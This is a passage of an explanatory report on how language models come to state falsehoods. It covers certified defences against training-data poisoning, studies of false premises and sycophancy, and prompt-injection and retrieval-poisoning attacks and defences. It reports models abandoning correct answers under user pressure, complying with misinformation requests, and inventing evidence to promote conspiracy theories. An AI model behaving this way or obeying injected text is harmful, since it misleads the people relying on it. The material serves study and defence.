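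The table can't be read as a list of doses for language models. The theorem assumes that honest inputs are spread evenly in all directions, which is not true of text. In its main form, it also needs about 150 billion honest examples for a regression with 1.7 million parameters, although Hoang describes a version that needs fewer. The extension to neural networks is informal. The experiments, on artificial data and small pictures of digits and clothes, show the expected trade-off between a model's flexibility and its exposure to poisoning, but the poisoning experiments on language models by Zhang and colleagues and by Souly and colleagues did not.

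### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a training method that comes with a certificate for each answer:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups. The rule uses only the example's own content, so adding one example never moves another.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group, fixing all the random choices in advance, so that the same group always produces the same model.
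3. Every model answers the question, and the answer with the most votes wins.

An inserted document goes into one group and can change only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The certificate therefore covers a number of insertions equal to about half the lead. If 100 models split 70 to 30, the lead is 40 and the certificate covers about 20 inserted documents. Exactly 20 could produce a 50–50 tie, which the tie-breaking rule would decide. Altering an existing document counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

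An answer can be certified against 250 false documents only if it leads by about 500 votes. To get that lead, the developer would have to train at least 500 models that all agree, or about 1,250 that split 70 to 30.

The proof holds whatever the planted documents contain, so even a forgery that passes every filter affects only one vote. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the proof also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained without planted data.

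The certificate counts documents, however, and one person can write many of them. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) objects that a limit on the number of bad examples does not account for a supplier who corrupts everything they supply. A developer could respond by grouping documents by website or supplier instead. The same proof would then count corrupted websites, and a forger with one site could change only one vote, however many pages the site had, though a forger with 300 sites could still change 300 votes.

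### What the vote costs

Each model trains on only a fraction of the data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this on handwritten digits, everyday photographs and traffic signs. The certificate column gives the number of training pictures that could be inserted or deleted while half of the test pictures still had a correct and certified answer.

| Training pictures | Number of models | Certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
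|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 448 | 96% | 77% |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93% | 50% |
| 50,000 photographs | 50 | 9 | 70% | 56% |
| 50,000 photographs | 250 | 5 | 56% | 35% |
| 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | None | 45% | 23% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89% | 74% |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 56% | 36% |

A model can learn to recognize digits from 20 or 50 examples, so adding models increases the number of false examples the method is guaranteed to tolerate. Photographs are harder to learn, and with 1,000 models, each has only 50 to learn from. The models' votes are then split among different answers, and fewer than half of the test pictures get a correct answer, let alone a guaranteed one.

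Training takes little extra computation, since the data is divided among the models. Most of the extra computation comes when the models are used, because every question has to go to every model. Refinements such as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which uses each example to train more than one model, can certify predictions against more false data but still need a vote among the models.

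### Certificates for language models

By 2026 researchers had applied the method to language models, but only for fine-tuning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each group. The models voted on which tool to call for each request. For the median test case, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the winning vote to a different valid tool. The maximum possible with 500 models is about 250.

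The vote chose the right tool in 67% of tests, compared with 40% for the original model. Voting took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, while the original model took 0.3 seconds. Running all the models at once would remove the delay but require far more hardware. When the researchers fine-tuned only the last three layers of each model, answers came about six times faster, but the median certificate fell to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

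Longer answers are harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it. If an adversary can change the third token, a certificate for the fourth no longer holds. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish between *stability*, where no token changes, and *validity*, where the adversary cannot produce a particular harmful text. They tested both on models trained to be helpful and harmless, with the data split into 20 groups. Using their best voting rule for stability, they could certify about the first eight tokens of an answer against one changed example, and about one token against nine. Validity certificates covered more tokens against nine changed examples, where the basic method certified that the model would not produce the first eight or nine tokens of a given harmful answer. However, a certificate against one wording of a falsehood doesn't cover other wordings.

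The vote may protect better than the certificate guarantees, because the proof assumes that a single bad example can corrupt an entire model. In one test, researchers manipulated 10% of the examples, far more than any certificate with 20 models could cover. The attack succeeded in less than 6% of cases against the vote, compared with up to 49% against a single model.

All 500 tool-using models began as copies of the same pretrained model, so a falsehood from pretraining would be in every copy, and all 500 could vote for it. To certify resistance to false web pages, a developer would have to split the pretraining data, and nobody appears to have done this for a large language model. Dividing a 15-trillion-token training set like FineWeb among 500 models would leave each with 30 billion tokens. At 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Graf and colleagues used, that is enough for a model of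 about 750 million parameters, which is far smaller than a leading model.

Narang and colleagues avoid having to run several models for each query by training a single new model on answers that the separate models agree on. They fine-tune one model per data supplier, then use these models together to generate the new training answers, token by token. In the simplest version, each possible token gets the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, and the results are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose one supplier has planted the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. Its model gives 450 a probability of 0.8 and 350 a probability of 0.2, while a second model gives them 0.01 and 0.99. Averaging would give 450 a probability of about 0.4. Taking the lowest values gives 0.01 for 450 and 0.2 for 350, which scale to about 0.05 and 0.95.

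In experiments, the new model kept the skills that the suppliers' data had in common and lost much of the unwanted behaviour. These results don't provide a formal guarantee. The rule also suppresses any claim that only one supplier includes, whether true or false.

### A fact that only ten documents mention

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on all defences of this kind. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to answer a question reliably, then no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. The intuition is that if N/n examples are poisoned, a random sample of n will contain one on average, so the learner can't count on a clean sample of the size it needs.

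They prove this for several artificial problems. The one most like an isolated fact is *instance memorization*, in which the answer to one question gives no help with any other. Take a billion documents, only ten of which mention a certain disease. A learner that receives documents at random has to go through about 100 million to expect one that mentions it. The lethal dose is then roughly

N / n = 1,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 10

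This makes sense because ten false documents would match the ten true ones. By the same calculation, the dose for a fact mentioned in a million documents is about a million. These figures are approximate because the conjecture leaves out a constant factor and also lets the adversary delete documents.

Real facts are seldom completely isolated. A false claim about gravity conflicts with much of physics, which helps explain why Slocum and colleagues needed more documents to plant one. The conjecture is also about the best possible learner, so an actual language model may fail at a lower dose of false data.

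Voting has the same limit. If ten documents mention the disease, at most ten models can have been trained on any of them, whether the developer trains 500 models or 5,000. Even if all the others abstain, the lead can't exceed ten votes, and the certificate can't exceed five documents. The certificate is smaller still if models need several documents to learn a fact. If each needed 100, at most 100 models could learn a fact from 10,000 documents, and the certificate could cover no more than 50 planted documents.

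If the conjecture is true, no other defence can do much better than voting, since Wang and colleagues show that voting comes within a constant factor of the limit when its models learn as efficiently as possible. The way to improve voting is to make its models learn more from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by training on altered copies of each picture, which roughly doubled the certificates for photographs and tripled them for traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

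*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates attacks on many answers at once, because documents that change one answer may not affect another. Ghitu and Wicker use this by certifying prompts in batches. When they certified prompts one at a time against nine changed examples, they could certify the first token of only 26% to 55% of prompts. When the adversary had to spread the same nine changes over a whole batch, they could certify more than 92%. Batch certification helps against an adversary who wants to degrade a model in general, but gives little protection against one who wants to plant a single falsehood.

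### Stable answers can be false

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be false. If most medical text recommends a treatment that later turns out to be useless, 500 models may all recommend it, and the answer gets the largest possible certificate.

The proof also applies to documents that an adversary has already planted. If there are fewer of them than the certificate covers, the same models trained on clean data would have given the same answer. If there are more, the certificate guarantees nothing. In April 2024, at most four models could have learned from the team's two blog posts and two preprints that bixonimania was a real disease. If every other model abstained, the lead would be four votes and the certificate would cover two documents, fewer than the four planted. Such a small certificate is a useful warning that an answer is based on very little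 text, but a real disease described in only four honest documents would get the same warning.

Stability also makes wrong answers harder to correct. If 249 false documents can't change an answer, neither can 249 true ones, including retraction notices and reports of a new discovery. To correct a wrong answer, the developer would have to delete the documents that made the false claim and retrain the models that had learned from them.

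## False statements and instructions in the prompt

Voting among models limits the effect of false training documents, but it doesn't protect against a false statement in the prompt, because every model receives the same prompt. A model can't ignore what users write, since the prompt is also its only source for much of the information it needs.

A user may mention a penicillin allergy, attach last month's sales figures or report that a company changed its chief executive yesterday. The model usually has no way to check such statements, and it would be useless if it rejected them. Users also ask it to reason from premises nobody believes, for example to work out how much tax a shop would owe if the rate doubled. The model therefore has to accept a premise in one conversation that it should question in another, and the wording may be the same in both.

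A model can use a premise from the prompt without asserting it by giving a conditional answer, such as "If the rate is 40%, the tax on £1,000 is £400", which is true whatever the actual rate is. But models often leave out the "if", and "The tax on £1,000 is £400" is false if the rate is 20%.

### Premises that a model can use

Models question a premise less often when it gives them something to calculate with. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, October 2026) tested this with arithmetic word problems. Madiraju added a question that the problem lacked the information to answer, along with a premise that the problem did not support. In one case the premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, and the model correctly answered that the problem gave no financial information. When the premise was that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

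| Model | Flagged the gap, useless premise | Flagged the gap, usable premise | Gave an answer, useless premise | Gave an answer, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Each percentage comes from 150 problems with a premise about someone in the problem. Madiraju also tested premises about people the problem did not mention. Across both versions, models flagged the gap 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise was usable. The difference was smaller, but still present, in the larger model of each family.

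Madiraju points out that going along with the premise can be legitimate. The prompt didn't tell the models to rely only on the original problem, and in ordinary conversation a cooperative listener accepts what the speaker takes for granted. On that reading, an answer of $42 means "$42, assuming your price is right". The premises were also unsupported rather than false. The experiment therefore shows what models do by default, not that they fail at a check they were asked to make. The default is more worrying when the premise comes from a retrieved page or another program, because only the user is entitled to set the terms of the question.

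That defence is weaker for another of his tests, in which the model could have checked the numbers against the problem. He took a worked solution and either deleted an intermediate number or replaced it with a wrong one. When the change was near the end, Gemma-4-E2B still reached the correct answer 98% of the time if the number was missing, but only 35% of the time if it was wrong. Across all positions, the model flagged the wrong number in about a third of cases.

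Madiraju then told this model to first label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject, and then respond. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, so a better instruction might work.

A model can also accept a premise that contradicts a fact it reliably gets right when asked directly. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested models on drugs whose brand and generic names they could match almost perfectly, asking for misinformation that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B complied with 47. Telling the models they were allowed to refuse raised refusals to 32 of 50 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o, but made little difference to the Llama models. These models are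 old and newer ones may well do better, but the result shows why testing factual recall is a poor substitute for testing how a model handles false premises.

### Falsehoods in the background of a question

A prompt can assert a falsehood openly or take it for granted while asking about something else. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared the two in Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. For each of 25 facts, they wrote five prompts that framed the same falsehood differently. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts incorrectly.

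Eighteen of those errors came from prompts that presupposed the falsehood and asked about something else. When the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model got between one and four of the 25 facts wrong, depending on the framing. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because a response can answer the question without correcting the falsehood. For example, if a user asks which harbour to visit in Sydney, the capital of Australia, the model might recommend a harbour and leave the mistake about the capital uncorrected. A chatbot that corrected every slip would be tiresome, though failing to correct a mistake about a drug dose could be dangerous.

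Davide and Collovà also looked for the true answer inside the model, using the same kind of Jacobian lens as Sutradhar and Roger. In 25 cases where the model gave the falsehood, the lens ranked the true answer among the most likely words in the middle layers. When they removed the component of the model's internal numbers that corresponded to the false word, the model gave the correct answer in 11 of the 25 cases. Removing a random component, or one for an unrelated word, did not correct any of them.

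The result suggests that the prompt had displaced an answer the model could otherwise have given. Davide and Collovà go further and describe the model as knowing the truth and suppressing it. A simpler explanation is that once the most probable word was removed, the model produced the next most probable one, which was correct in 11 cases. The method can't serve as a general defence, because somebody has to know which word is false before removing it.

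They also trained a probe that separated true from false statements with 77% accuracy, but removing the direction it had found corrected none of the answers. A probe used to inspect a model can evidently detect a pattern related to truth that has little influence on what the model writes.

### Disagreement and repetition

Users often object to a correct answer. *Are You Sure?* (2023) tested ten models on seven classification tasks and found that the models changed their answers 46% of the time when a simulated user challenged them. Accuracy fell by 17% on average.

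Such challenges often combine the user's disagreement with a wrong answer that the user proposes. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the two and finds that, for short factual answers, the proposed wrong answer accounts for almost all of the effect. This is compatible with the earlier result, because doubting one answer in a two-option classification task points to the other, while doubting a date leaves thousands of alternatives.

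Sometimes a model also abandons a correct answer that it had only reached by luck. In an example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to follow an arithmetic procedure for 54 rounds and decide whether the result was below 93.5. The correct result was 87. The model calculated 93 and answered "smaller", which was right despite the wrong number. When the user said they were fairly confident that this was wrong, the model announced a careful recalculation, showed almost none of it, got 94, and changed its answer to the wrong one. It had no sound calculation to defend, but a count of changed answers would treat this case the same as one where the model abandoned a well-supported fact.

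A user who repeats a claim gives the model no new evidence for it. In 2026, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona published a study in *Scientific Reports* that tested how repetition affects models. According to ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026), they wrote 100 false statements, such as "A square has five sides", and presented each one to seven models 50 times in a row, keeping the earlier exchanges in the context.

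All seven models sometimes affirmed false statements, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08% of its responses to GPT-3.5 in 12.3%. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first but affirmed 18 of them at the fiftieth repetition, so testing each statement only once would have missed most of the problem. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Kelley reports in *Study*, the university's own account, that all seven were more susceptible on obscure topics.

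In a separate test with increasingly forceful arguments, DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods in 22.2% of its responses. That figure is less reliable than the others because the model often replied sarcastically, and human raters disagreed about what the model meant.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their earlier errors when the researchers presented the wrong answers in a fresh conversation, although some of these models had made few errors. This is what one would expect if the falsehood existed only in the context. The senior author, Marvin Slepian, says the same weaknesses persisted over the three years of the study. However, the newest model tested dates from early 2025, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to the models people use now.

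### Telling a model to be accurate

The obvious way to protect a model from false premises and pressure from users is to tell it to be accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested such an instruction in a difficult case, where the prompt also told the model to argue for a conspiracy theory.

Their four experiments involved 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model and rated it again. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten theories as false. The table covers the conversations in which the model was told to argue for the theory.

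| Model and conditions | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 points |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 points |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
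| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2, allowed to invent evidence | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

OpenAI's standard safeguards did little to stop GPT-4o from raising belief in conspiracy theories, but instructing the model to be accurate cut the rise by nearly two-thirds. The instruction hardly affected the model's arguments against conspiracy theories, which still lowered belief by 11 points. Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it had been promoting. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

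In the other conversations, the model went on arguing for the theory and still had 64% of its usual effect, although few of its claims were false. Choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context can make a false theory look plausible, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For example, a list of real government cover-ups makes an imaginary one seem more likely. Even an answer guaranteed to contain only true sentences can therefore leave a reader with a false belief.

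The differences between the newer models show that a developer's choices matter. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, while the other three complied in most conversations. The harm was reversible in the short term. When the researchers revealed the deception and had a model correct the false claims, participants believed the theories less than they had at the start.

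The instruction worked because GPT-4o could already distinguish most of the true claims from the false ones, since people have written a great deal about the moon landings and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The same instruction adds no information about a subject the model has encountered only in a forged document, so it would not have exposed bixonimania in April 2024. Warnings have also been partly effective in medicine. In tests by Mount Sinai researchers, models repeated or elaborated on invented medical details in up to 83% of simulated cases. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that a cautionary prompt reduced the rate but did not bring it to zero.

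### False notes in stored memory

A false note in a chatbot's memory may record the user's own mistake or something from a page the model read. Either way, the falsehood remains when the user starts a new conversation. If the software saved only the statement, the model also has no record of whether it came from the user or a website.

Software can store each note's source and date, ask the user before saving anything from outside text, and let the user inspect and delete notes. These measures make a false note easier to trace and remove. They don't reveal that the note is false, and a user who entered false information by mistake will probably approve saving it.

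### Instructions hidden in data

Outside text should not be able to control whether a model saves a note, refuses a request or uses a tool, or which of the developer's rules it applies. Prompt injection can interfere with any of these decisions. The inseparability theorem, which Pant and colleagues published in June 2026, concerns whether a model can ever be completely safe from prompt injection.

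Let s be the developer's instructions, u a piece of outside text, and C(s, u) the model's probabilities for each of these control decisions. The theorem is about the following requirement:

If u and u′ have the same meaning, then C(s, u) = C(s, u′).

A model that meets this requirement may refuse a request because of what it asks for, but its decision can't depend on irrelevant details of wording or encoding. The theorem holds that no mechanism working only inside a model's shared processing can guarantee this for every input. It has three assumptions:

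1. Outside text enters the computation that produces the control decisions. This is true of ordinary language models, which have to process a document to answer questions about it.
2. The model can tell trusted text from untrusted text only by its internal representations of them, and the two kinds of representation overlap.
3. The same content can take an unlimited number of forms, and the model has learned to treat them alike only from a limited number of training examples.

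For the second assumption, Pant and colleagues use the error formula from the two-worlds argument, ½ × (1 − TV), where TV now compares the internal representations of trusted and untrusted text. If the two kinds of text are equally common and TV is 0.96, even the best possible detector would mislabel ½ × 0.04, or 2%, of passages. That error rate might be acceptable for accidental confusion, but an adversary can keep trying until a passage gets through.

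### How much the assumptions carry

The overlap between representations is easy to prove only for single tokens. The word "help" starts with the same internal numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. In later layers, a word's representation also reflects its position and the text before it, which often reveal where it came from. Pant and colleagues assume these later representations overlap too.

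They support the assumption of overlap with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing 300 sets of developers' instructions with 300 user messages at five layers. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups, which is higher when they differ more, was between 0.61 and 0.91. These scores don't prove that the groups overlap, since two completely separate groups can also produce moderate values. Overlap is plausible, but it remains an assumption of the theorem.

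The proof has a more serious problem in its last step. Pant and colleagues correctly argue that good behaviour on a finite set of examples can't guarantee good behaviour on all the others, but it doesn't follow, as they conclude, that the model must break the requirement on some untested text. A calculator may add every pair of numbers correctly even though nobody has tested them all. A model that refuses every request also meets the requirement, because its decision never changes, and it can do so with instructions and data in one shared pathway. Such a model would be useless, but it shows that the three assumptions are not enough to prove that failure is inevitable.

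Training and testing on examples still can't, by themselves, guarantee full resistance. A proof would have to come from somewhere else, such as an analysis of the model's weights or a restriction built into the system. This weaker conclusion matters to buyers nearly as much as the stronger claim, because developers usually offer training and testing as evidence.

Real models have failed in experiments. Pant and colleagues cite published cases in which a model's refusal changed although the meaning of the request had not. In their own small test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both resisted all five injections. The injected text changed the length and wording of some answers, but they acknowledge that this does not violate their requirement, because the decision to refuse stayed the same.

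The theorem does not cover three kinds of design. One processes instructions and outside text in separate parts of the system, with a restricted connection between them. Another blocks outside text from reaching the computation that makes control decisions. The third uses an ordinary program outside the model to make those decisions.

Labelling text inside the model is a less certain defence. ASIDE, a design from 2025, gives instruction tokens and data tokens different internal representations from the first layer on. An outsider can copy a marker in the prompt but can't forge these representations. Pant and colleagues count this as the kind of separation their theorem requires. But the label only shows where a token came from, and the model still has to learn to act on it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, therefore lists ASIDE among the defences whose protection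 is measured rather than proved.

### Control outside the model

A proof is much easier when a separate program makes the decisions, because that program can be short and predictable. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes this approach for agents, which are models that use tools such as email and calendars. Shkolnikov describes it as proving that an agent's tool calls comply with a policy on what each tool may do and how data may flow between tools. For example, a policy might allow an assistant to send a confidential report only to addresses the user supplied. The program would then block the message if the model followed a web page's instruction to send the report elsewhere.

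This proof covers the agent's tool calls but not the content of its written answers. If the same web page gave the wrong opening hours for a museum, the agent could repeat them without breaking a policy about tools and data flow.

Shkolnikov's own design, from July 2026, extends the idea to everything the model reads. It assigns each piece of text to one of four *trust rings* according to how the text arrived. The operator's instructions are trusted most, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents, and finally web pages and tool results. The text's content doesn't affect its ring, so a web page can't gain authority by claiming to come from the operator.

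A program called the monitor then applies fixed rules. It takes the task from the most trusted ring present. Anything derived from several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one, and keeps that level when the software saves or processes it further. The monitor allows an action only if the inputs controlling it are trusted enough. Because there are only a few rings, Shkolnikov could check the rules exhaustively. He found no exceptions in 8,729 combinations of inputs and proved that the result extends to longer chains of inputs. Outside text can therefore never change the assigned task or authorise an action, even if it completely misleads the model, provided that the monitor works correctly and the operator has assigned the rings properly.

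The answer's text needs a different defence because the model still writes it. Before answering, the model rewrites each less trusted source as plain facts and removes any commands. The software then labels the rewritten sources by ring and passes them to the model for the final answer. Shkolnikov tested this with an unmodified Gemma 4 26B model.

| Test | Without the defence | With the defence |
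|---|---|---|
| Resisted injected instructions | 27% | 94% |
| Followed the more trusted source in a conflict | 52% | 100% |
| Credited a web-only fact to its source | 0% | 92% |
| Kept a planted false fact out of the answer | 67% | 82% |
| Quality on ordinary tasks | 77% | 73% |

He then had a second model search for injections that would defeat the finished defence. Resistance fell from 94% to 87%, while unauthorised actions remained at zero. With only 30 scenarios for each type of adversary, the true resistance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 95%. Shkolnikov also designed these attacks himself, so outsiders may find weaknesses that he missed. He says that a defence its own author can't break meets only a minimum standard.

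### A false statement needs no authority

Planted false facts show the smallest improvement in the table, from 67% to 82%, and there are so few cases that the rise could be due to chance. A small improvement is unsurprising because the prompt for the final answer instructs the model never to judge whether a claim is true or false. The prompt also instructs it to leave out claims that don't serve the request, which removes some planted facts but not false claims that are relevant. Shkolnikov acknowledges this limit, writing that resisting injection "governs whether an untrusted source can act, not what it can say".

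His design does make some false answers less misleading. In one example, the operator asks for a summary of information about the Sydney Opera House, and only a web page mentions guided tours. The answer attributes the claim about tours to "a web source", which is accurate whether or not the tours exist and lets the reader see that the claim has weaker support. The attribution qualifies the claim as an "if" does in a conditional answer, although a reader in a hurry may overlook it.

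The rule for conflicts can do harm when the trusted source is wrong. If a hospital had loaded the Cureus article into its document collection, a model following the rule would favour the article over a retraction notice from a web search. The operator could rank the journal's website higher, but would then have to trust everything published there. Any fixed ranking of sources involves a trade-off between resisting lies and accepting corrections.

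A false statement can also affect an action that the user has authorised. If a user asks an assistant to pay an attached invoice, the assistant has to get the amount from the invoice. If the invoice lists £900 instead of £90, it contains no instruction to detect, and the assistant will pay £900 unless a monitor has a rule that stops it. Such a rule could require the user to confirm the amount, or allow payments only to known suppliers.

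## False pages in search results and retrieved documents

A false web page can mislead everyone whose question leads the model to retrieve it, and its author doesn't have to wait for a developer to train a new model. But the page has to get through several steps before it can affect an answer.

### From question to answer

1. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns candidate pages from its index.
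3. A ranking program scores the candidates and keeps a few.
4. The software chooses what to add to the context: a whole page, a passage, or only the snippet of about 25 words that appears under a search result.
5. The model writes an answer from that text.

A false page can do harm from the second step on. If it pushes a true page out of the few that the ranking program keeps, the answer may get worse even if the model repeats nothing from the false page. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that each answer cites only a handful of documents, so a page's visibility depends largely on being among them.

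The chance that a planted statement reaches the user is a product of two others:

P(in the answer) = P(the model receives it) × P(in the answer, once received)

Many experiments measure only the last factor. PoisonedRAG, an influential attack from 2024, showed that a few malicious texts in a document collection could make a model give the attacker's chosen answer to a chosen question. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with retrieved text.) The attack assumed that an outsider could add texts to the collection. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) argue in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that this assumption is often unrealistic for a private collection. On the open web, anyone can publish a page, but a search may not find it.

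### One page about hot dogs

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested whether a single web page could change chatbots' answers. He said in an interview, Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he had received a tip that people were doing this just by publishing blog posts. He wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. It claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology journalists and ranked them by their results at a made-up championship in South Dakota, with Germain first at 7.5 hot dogs. The whole trick took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

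Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking when Germain asked about it. He reported that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, so he added a line saying it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take the article more seriously. That line should have made no difference, since a hoaxer can add it as easily as an honest writer.

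The answers changed again once other sites had written about the hoax. On 25 February, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) shared an answer from the chatbot Grok that called the article deliberately fake and the championship nonexistent, though it still began by naming Germain as the reigning, "self-proclaimed" champion. One unverified comment about one chatbot is weak evidence, but the change is to be expected when pages exposing a hoax outnumber the hoax itself. Although the post's title refers to training data, a page that affects answers within a day almost certainly reached the chatbot through search, not training.

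### Subjects with no true page

Germain's page had hardly any competition. Gizmodo notes that Google's record of searches for the topic is a flat line. A forger writing about a subject with 10,000 good pages has to outrank nearly all of them and may still supply only one of the ten pages that the model reads. If the subject has no good pages, the forged page is the most relevant result. There is also unlikely to be a page denying its claim, because nobody writes that a contest did not take place until someone has said that it did. Bixonimania also benefited from this lack of other pages.

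These gaps, or data voids, are central to a dispute about the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin websites whose articles DFRLab found in Common Crawl. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project figure in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Axios was reporting on a study by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard concluded that the network was trying to influence chatbots more than readers. In NewsGuard's test, chatbots repeated false claims 33% of the time.

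Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence that the network had manipulated chatbots. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university. In Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, the researchers add that most of those references debunked the material. The references were concentrated in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had covered poorly.

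Thirteen prompts are a small sample, and the choice of questions probably accounts for part of the gap between 5% and 33%. Ridl, a site about Russian politics, argues that false stories do best on obscure topics until they attract attention, which fits both results. The data-void explanation is reassuring for an average user, who has to ask about an obscure subject in specific terms to get one of these pages, but much less so for someone who wants a guarantee, because no reliable outlet will have covered a story that a forger has just invented.

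NewsGuard's later audit suggests that chatbots made this problem worse by answering more questions. The Decoder reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes this as a doubling and attributes it to web access and a policy of declining fewer questions. If every other answer corrected the claim, corrections also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose by less, from 26% (18 in 69) to 35%.

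The most recent large test had better results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each story and put them to six chatbots with web access in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled.

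The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also checked ordinary search results, counting a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. By that standard, ordinary search left false stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the summaries. Google replied that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The questions are certainly unrepresentative, but testing resistance requires asking about false claims.

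NPR also reports on a working paper in which Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce. These separate tests support the data-void explanation.

### Before and after a fact check

News creates temporary data voids, because a false picture can circulate for hours before anyone has checked it. From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested how chatbots' answers changed once a fact check was published. They asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim just before publication and again afterwards. Full Fact's August report lists 39 major errors from the first five months but not the total number of answers, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

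| False claim | Before the fact check | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A fake photo of a Ryanair cabin window is real | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed | All three corrected themselves |
| A fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission is real | Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro agreed | Grok corrected itself; the two Gemini models did not |
| A fake picture shows a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed | Grok still agreed |
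| New York's mayor said that Britain had "lost its moral compass" | Grok agreed | Grok corrected this, but denied that he was the mayor |

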